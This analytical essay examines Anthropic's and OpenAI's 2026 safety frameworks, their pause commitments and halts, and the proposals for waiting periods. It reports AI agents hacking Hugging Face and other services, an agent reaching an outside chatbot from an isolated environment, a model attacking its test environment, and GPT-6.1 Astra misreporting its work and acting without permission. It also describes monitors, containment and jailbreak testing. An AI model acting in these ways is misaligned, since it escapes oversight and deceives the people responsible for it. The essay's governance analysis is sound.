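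Of the defenders, Paul Christiano had the most reservations. He had founded the research group whose evaluation team became METR, and had advocated such policies himself. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* he guessed that a very good policy, well implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He expected signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, and developers to then either manage the danger or pause when their protections were clearly inadequate. Even then, he wrote, it would be reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction isn't "responsible". He thought a world united around reducing the risk could do better with a long, enforced global pause, but considered such a pause unlikely without clearer evidence of danger. He wanted voluntary policies to lead to regulation.

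The tenfold figure is a guess, and both assumptions behind it now look weaker. Warning signs did appear as models improved, but Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. The other assumption was that developers would pause when protections were inadequate. Christiano worried mainly about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out, and Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted 29 months.

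### Nine versions in three years

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, tests with a sixfold margin, an implied duty to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Requires a case that a model is far enough from each threshold, in place of fixed tests; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
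| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the set of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separates company plans from industry recommendations; makes pause commitments depend on competitors; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
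| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold; limits who sees unredacted Risk Reports |

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, shows that the gate was already changing before the rewrite. Under version 1.0, Anthropic continued unless a test gave a warning. Version 2.0 partly answered Campos by requiring the company to make an affirmative case that the model was safely short of each threshold, which moved the policy towards a stage gate. It also removed the sixfold margin, because Anthropic no longer thought anyone could say with confidence how large a margin should be.

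Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But it no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level was many users reaching an unguarded model, and that few employees would be capable of stealing one. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, but the change shows that a company that writes its own requirements can loosen them just before they take effect.

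The ASL-3 decision was still the policy's clearest success. Anthropic added the safeguards without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold. They included classifiers that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these tools and says that it introduced them at reasonable cost. This is the company's assessment of itself, from a case where the safeguards were ready and nobody had to stop work for long.

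### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic gives three reasons for rewriting the policy. First, the thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The company says it could have written easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

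Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and separately lists what it recommends for the whole industry. The two lists differ most for automated research, meaning AI that could replace or dramatically speed up teams of top researchers. Under the recommendations for that stage, every frontier developer should make a strong argument that even states can't steal or misuse its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, can misuse them, and that the models don't have dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security projects, monitor its AI development closely, test its models' behaviour, attack its own safeguards and publish what it finds. Anthropic could finish most of this work without being able to make the argument that the recommendations require before a developer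 can safely proceed.

What remains of the commitment to pause is in Appendix A of the policy and applies mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold. The table gives the wording in version 3.4.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
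| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a competitor whose safeguards are weak. Anthropic calls this situation likely in the policy's introduction and gives it as the reason for rewriting the policy, but says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

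Anthropic has also changed two of its thresholds since February. It first defined the automated research threshold as a model that could compress two years of progress into one. In April it explained that it meant the progress of AI capabilities, which is harder to double than researchers' productivity. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a ninefold gain, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. In July Anthropic added that the pace must be double both what it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed much. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the threshold isn't met, however large AI's contribution. This fits the aim of detecting runaway improvement, but a company could depend on AI for most of its research without meeting the threshold.

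The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons originally covered AI that could "significantly help" capable groups cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. The change lowered the required harm but raised the required help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in its August assessment, Anthropic said its models may give relevant groups significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic alone decided on the change, which it says tracks the real danger better. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists both revisions in the opening chapter.

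### The argument that stopping alone backfires

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one pauses to add safeguards while others continue with weak ones, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

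Whether the argument works depends on how the risks combine. As an invented example, suppose a careful developer's superintelligence has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has an independent 10% chance. If both build, the total risk is about 11.8% (1 − 0.98 × 0.90). If the careful developer stops, it falls to 10%. A careless rival is therefore not a reason to continue by itself, because continuing adds to the total risk. To lower the total by continuing, the careful developer would have to bring the rival's risk below about 8.2%, for instance by sharing safety methods or helping to pass a law.

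The result changes if the first developer to get there prevents or displaces the other. If each is equally likely to win, the careful developer's participation lowers the risk from 10% to 6%, the average of 2% and 10%. But this assumes that a single company can end the race by winning it, and the policy doesn't address what that company would do with its position. The example also leaves out speed. If two competitors push each other to move faster, both may take more risk than either would alone.

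Critics reply that a gate doesn't constrain Anthropic if it opens when a competitor gets close. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that almost no meaningful commitments on releasing models remain. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, then judges that argument itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin also faults the company for dropping its unilateral commitments, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's criticisms with a list of costly steps the company had taken anyway, including delaying a model.

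The critics are right that, in the most likely case, the rules require no delay. Version 1.0 also had an exception, but it applied only if there was a reckless actor and an approaching global catastrophe, whereas an ordinary competitor is now enough. The commitment to match careful competitors is more useful than the critics acknowledge, because it gives each company a reason to show others that it is careful. Yet if every developer adopted the same clause, they could all be strict or all be lax without anyone breaking a promise. To move from lax to strict, one developer would have to go first, or a government would have to bind them all.

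*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, sides with Anthropic, with reservations. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. It also finds the new reports and the Roadmap valuable, even though they still rely largely on self-reporting. However, it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Other leading developers have also weakened theirs, though that doesn't show that they were following Anthropic.

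GovAI's preference for honesty makes sense if Anthropic would have broken the old promise. But a promise can change what a company does. Painter's managers hired safety staff because missing safeguards could delay a launch, and a published goal gives them less reason to do so.

### Risk Reports and the threshold met in November

With fewer binding rules, the policy relies more on disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers its models' dangerous abilities, its safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry is imposing a high risk and defends its own work partly by pointing to competitors, it must explain how the comparison affected its decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If the argument about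 competitors plays a major role, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

The policy requires outside review if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic invited METR to review its reports before the policy required it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. A reviewer with access to private evidence can therefore get a company to improve its case, even without the power to stop anything.

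In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's later findings to show that Anthropic had crossed it.

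Outsiders can't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. This is a fair reason for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

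On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article credited to Zinner and a bot, Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or when it expected them.

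A good danger sign should allow early decisions based on a forecast. But under version 3.4, meeting the threshold doesn't stop anything by itself. The commitments in Appendix A depend on whether a highly capable model is imminent and on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that at the end of November the company delayed training its next model and adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. However, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents Anthropic's steps as voluntary.

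### Is the Roadmap a plan?

The part of the policy that looks most like an affirmative plan is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals in security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. Anthropic says the goals aren't hard commitments, and it grades its own progress toward them.

The Roadmap sets out conditions to maintain while AI improves, but doesn't name an end state. Anthropic wants to prevent the theft and misuse of its models, keep them acting in line with its published Constitution (a document describing how Claude should behave), and show policymakers how to manage AI risks worldwide. The company expects to replace each goal it reaches with a more demanding one, so the Roadmap gives no way to tell when the work is finished. The policy's industry-wide recommendations come closer to describing an end state, since under them outside bodies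 would judge every frontier developer's safety arguments by rules harmonised between countries. But Anthropic offers them as a way to get through a period of rapid advances, and they don't cover who should control superintelligence afterwards or for what purposes.

Anthropic's Roadmap sets dated goals, but Anthropic doesn't explain whether meeting them would be enough to make the strong argument that it recommends to the industry. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have automated its investigations of attacks and to be keeping central records of all its critical AI development, with AI checking them for suspicious behaviour. By 1 July 2027 it aims to have made most of a long list of security improvements. In October 2026 it retired its main alignment goal while it considers which goals are most effective. One check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, which may be a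 good reason to drop that check. But the only alignment commitment left on the Roadmap is to keep the public Constitution up to date.

Anthropic is the main actor and can assign its own staff and money, but it has less control over the policy goals. In July it counted its Advanced AI Framework as fulfilling its goal of writing a roadmap for policymakers. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes obligations for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic can publish a proposal itself, but the obligations depend on governments adopting them. Another goal is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a framework for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to publish one.

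The Roadmap is strongest on intermediate checks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters better than outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such weaknesses. An automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one to two days, while the bounty took weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, on eight questions, but the goal had a date and could have been missed.

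The Roadmap has a procedure for changing goals but no fallback plan for missing them. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it, and it must disclose missed goals in its Risk Reports. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from 15 May to 30 September, to free people for other security work. It also reported doubts that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. The Roadmap doesn't specify what the company would do if the AI came first. By October Anthropic had built prototypes of the networks, mostly without the corresponding physical security.

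Anthropic wrote that automated research was plausible as soon as early 2027 and that it expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then. In November 2026, it determined that it had met the threshold, seven weeks before the deadlines for attack investigations and central records and about three weeks after it retired the alignment goal. Because the determination rests on future models, Anthropic may still have time to finish the work, but neither the Roadmap nor the policy requires it to delay those models until the work is done.

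## OpenAI in 2026: what happened when a threshold was reached

Anthropic crossed its automated research threshold in November 2026 under a policy that no longer required it to stop. OpenAI's framework still called for a halt if a model reached the framework's highest capability level, and in August OpenAI found that a model might have reached it. OpenAI stopped or restricted work several times that summer and autumn, and its reports show how closely those halts followed the written rule.

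### High and Critical

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when OpenAI (2026) described its legal compliance that May. It covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm and sets two thresholds for each. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

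| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work of making a biological threat without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |
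| AI self-improvement | Gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

A High ability makes existing dangers significantly worse. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must apply suitable security controls while developing it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against harmful actions by the model itself before staff use the model on a large scale. A Critical ability creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent. It requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

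The framework refers to standards for High models but contains none for Critical ones, and it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified them. Anthropic had also left the requirements for its upper levels blank, but OpenAI attached a consequence to the omission. Read literally, though, the framework lets development resume once OpenAI has written a standard, and OpenAI decides whether that standard is good enough.

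The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision to the company's leadership, with oversight from a board committee.

### From July to the release of Astra

The halts began before any model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways that the company's existing tests didn't capture. OpenAI cut off its employees' access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

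Also in July, OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, the company's immediate response was to stop running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one. Some resumed under new controls, while others first needed further changes.

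On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and continued the rest under closer monitoring.

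In its 18 August post, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for the results of its actions, often while it uses software tools. The largest planned run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone took computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they should pause the activity.

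OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had achieved a perfect score on a public test of attack skills, but OpenAI worried that its training data included material from the test, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed serious flaws. Astra far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new test. In expert-led trials, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

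OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and harmful actions by the model on its own initiative. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, while Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why refusals alone would not be enough. OpenAI therefore added classifiers and account monitoring, and limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with plans to give defenders wider access later.

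To test for the other danger, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but the tests cover only the kind of misconduct OpenAI already knew to look for.

OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. In the weeks before, the company had restricted Astra's development but never stopped it completely. Not halting is defensible, because OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, as Karnofsky's buffer recommends, and the framework calls for a full halt only while no Critical standard exists. But the company had to write its requirements when it already had a model that needed to meet them. It described its aims, such as safeguards that "robustly prevent"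 misuse, but published no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether it set a demanding standard or one it knew Astra could meet.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Doubts soon arose about the new controls. On about 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that an agent had contacted an outside chatbot while training in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

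During the pause, teams of AI agents tested OpenAI's defences. After the Hugging Face attack, the company had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October. The company said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

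OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but hasn't described those safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

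At the end of September, OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor, Astra, in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission, at times using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the training pause did not cover this model.

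In Cooper's terms, the decision was closer to Recycle than Kill, because OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later versions from it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the decision to the "normal course" of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. His explanation makes it hard to know how much the safety concern influenced the decision, because a company would also have commercial reasons not to sell an assistant that misreports its own work.

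### What triggered each halt

| Halt | Trigger | What OpenAI restricted | What ended it | Had OpenAI published the rule beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-task model, reported 20 July | Failures during internal use | Employees' access | New tests, monitoring and user controls | No, and existing tests had missed the failures |
| After the Hugging Face attack, July | Incident | Runs that could execute code or use the internet | Approval of each job under new controls | No, OpenAI defined the controls afterwards |
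| Astra, 7 August | Possible Critical cyber ability | Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | Meeting those controls | The threshold, but not the controls |
| Two-week pause, disclosed 18 August | Incident, with the Astra finding also cited | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Stronger security and monitoring | No |
| Largest run, until 28 August | Same causes | One run for future versions of Astra | New safety and security requirements | No, OpenAI wrote them during the hold |
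| About 20 September to 1 October | Incident | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Attack tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, end of September | Poor results on honesty and respect for limits | Public release | Nothing, as OpenAI plans other models from the same base | No capability threshold applied |

In its posts of 7 and 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI doesn't name the person who ordered the halts or mention advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Readers can only assume that the leadership decided, as the framework provides.

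Only the early August restriction on Astra was clearly triggered by one of the framework's thresholds. The cause of the two-week pause is less certain. In August, OpenAI cited both the attack and the Astra finding, but by September it linked the pause only to the attack. The dates support the September account. If the pause was over by 18 August, as the first post implies, it began by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

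The attack also exposed a gap in the framework, which concentrates on what a model can do and what OpenAI must do before deploying it. In this case, the danger came from testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models below the Critical level, since Astra, the first model OpenAI designated Critical, wasn't involved. OpenAI was testing them without their usual safeguards because it expected isolation to contain them. It admitted in August that its monitoring hadn't covered all training and internal runs that used tools.

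These events led OpenAI to change its rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI published its most detailed proposal in September.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally each document would be a safety case, the evidence-based argument that British nuclear operators must write. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, making it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

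The document would cover three layers of protection, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes as alignment training, containment and monitoring. To improve alignment, staff would remove training tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model recognises tests, with limits beyond which work would stop. For containment, teams would repeatedly attack their own isolated environments and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. Monitoring would have to catch known kinds of misconduct, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

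A second team member would write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to answer it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of this procedure. The safety case would then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a research head or vice-president, any one of whom could veto the run. Leaders responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If a new discovery undermined the argument, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause every affected run.

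The proposal would turn a tripwire into a stage gate. Under the 2025 framework, training of a new model normally continues until a test suggests that the model has reached a threshold, whereas the proposal would require a team to make the case for a run before it could start or continue. The automatic pause applies the same principle during the run, since an unanswered alert stops training. This is stricter than the FDA's rule for new drug trials, which lets a company begin if the agency hasn't objected within 30 days.

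The individual veto should make it harder to overlook a problem. As a hypothetical example, if three reviewers each had a 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judged independently, at least one would spot it 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³), but a majority would spot it only 64.8% of the time. Three executives who read the same document and report to the same chief executive are less independent, so the real gain would be smaller. The dissenting report guards against the one-sidedness of the Nimrod safety case.

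The proposal does not specify how strong the argument must be. A British nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that uses numerical risk targets, but OpenAI's reviewers work for the company and have no published limit to apply. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not other training or deployment. OpenAI said it was putting them into practice internally and expected to revise them.

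By November OpenAI had extended this approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, in which a model moves from isolated research to use by employees and then to public release, and must pass a safety review before each move. Earlier stages rely more on isolation and monitoring, and later ones more on the model's own good behaviour. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from the board committee, so the extent of that check depends on the case.

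Outside assessors will also examine the evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors may reveal that a safety case is weak, but OpenAI has proposed giving vetoes only to its own executives.

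### Did the gates work?

The case for OpenAI is that it stopped valuable work when it saw danger. It slowed its leading research, used computing power for monitoring and gave up a release while competitors were still launching models. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that, in a statement on 30 November, the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. The halts also produced results, as the September tests uncovered weaknesses that attackers or future models might have used, and Astra behaved much better than Sol in the test based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's restraint is more notable because it had no legal duty to wait for a regulator's permission before resuming.

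The less favourable interpretation is that OpenAI resumed work whenever it had fixed the latest fault. The September incident came about 23 days after the company restarted its largest run. The incident may have involved a different run, but the tests that followed found flaws in almost every remaining connection to the outside. If those flaws already existed in August, OpenAI had restarted its largest run under controls it hadn't tested hard enough. Its repairs are evidence that the earlier release condition was too weak.

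I give the second interpretation more weight as a judgement of the framework, because most of the halts came from people reacting to events its thresholds didn't cover. Those reactions are still useful evidence about OpenAI, since a company that ignored a hacked server or a dishonest model would be more dangerous, however good its written policy. But the next halt may depend on whether the same managers are equally cautious when a rival is ahead or the fault is harder to see.

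None of these halts has tested what happens when nobody knows how to fix the problem. The training pauses lasted days or weeks, which was long enough for engineers to find and repair the faults. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that later models "will demand more of us", but it did not say what evidence would be enough to continue or what it would do if it never got that evidence.

This matters most for the framework's self-improvement threshold. A model that reached it could produce more capable successors faster than people could study them. As with cybersecurity, the written rule is to stop until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, the company could base much of the cybersecurity standard on familiar computer security practice, but no comparable practice exists for supervising AI systems that do the research themselves.

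## The November 2026 proposals for waiting periods and capability limits

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed rules for AI systems that help build more capable successors, the danger that OpenAI's framework leaves least resolved. Dario Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait before using a new model to improve the next one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people.

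### Five principles for a law

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. In November, he turned part of this into five principles for American legislation.

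| Principle | What the law would require of frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to testing by government agencies or organisations that the government licenses |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether safety practices are adequate and work as described |
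| Speed limit | Wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Hold back models that reach set capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match |

Amodei would also let the government block a model's commercial release, or a company's internal training and use of it, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wants officials to follow a defined administrative procedure so that they can't decide arbitrarily or in secret. The power resembles the FDA's clinical hold but covers more of a company's internal work, including models that nobody outside may ever use. It would restrict Anthropic more than the company's own policy does, since that policy no longer requires it to stop whenever its safeguards fall short.

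Deciding when safeguards lag is the hard part. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's test, which is whether a model has reached a threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Someone must still decide which improvements correspond to which abilities, and Anthropic's own experience shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold at all. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects contested judgement calls under any procedure, given the state of risk assessment. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, still supports the power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

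Amodei wants the federal law to let states set stricter rules, and he wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress six weeks earlier was much weaker. According to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a critical personal blog that draws on Politico's reporting, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model under that draft, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead said two days after the report that the company would revise that part. Amodei named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit, so it is unclear which version Anthropic would press for in negotiations.

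### The control rod

Amodei uses "full recursive self-improvement" to mean models building their successors, which build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. He wrote that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. Companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, so a ban on all AI assistance would make little sense. Amodei proposed the waiting period to draw a line between these extremes. During the wait, a developer could use a new model for other work, but not to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

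He compares the wait to a control rod. When an atom splits in a reactor, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, and operators adjust them so that each split causes, on average, exactly one more, which keeps the power steady. In an AI company, a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. The wait "limits the speed of the AI automation loop", a phrase quoted in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

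The comparison to control rods is slightly off. A control rod reduces how many further splits each split causes, whereas a waiting period only postpones the improvement each model can make to the next, without reducing it. A waiting period is more like the small fraction of neutrons (under 1%) that emerge seconds or longer after a split instead of immediately. Without these late neutrons, a reactor's power could change too fast for operators to control. They give people time to move the rods, but they don't stop the reaction. A waiting period likewise helps most if someone can do something else, such as blocking the model, when a problem appears.

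The 60-day wait restrains developers more as research speeds up. It leaves researchers a sixth of a generation behind if a new model takes a year to build, and two generations behind if it takes a month.

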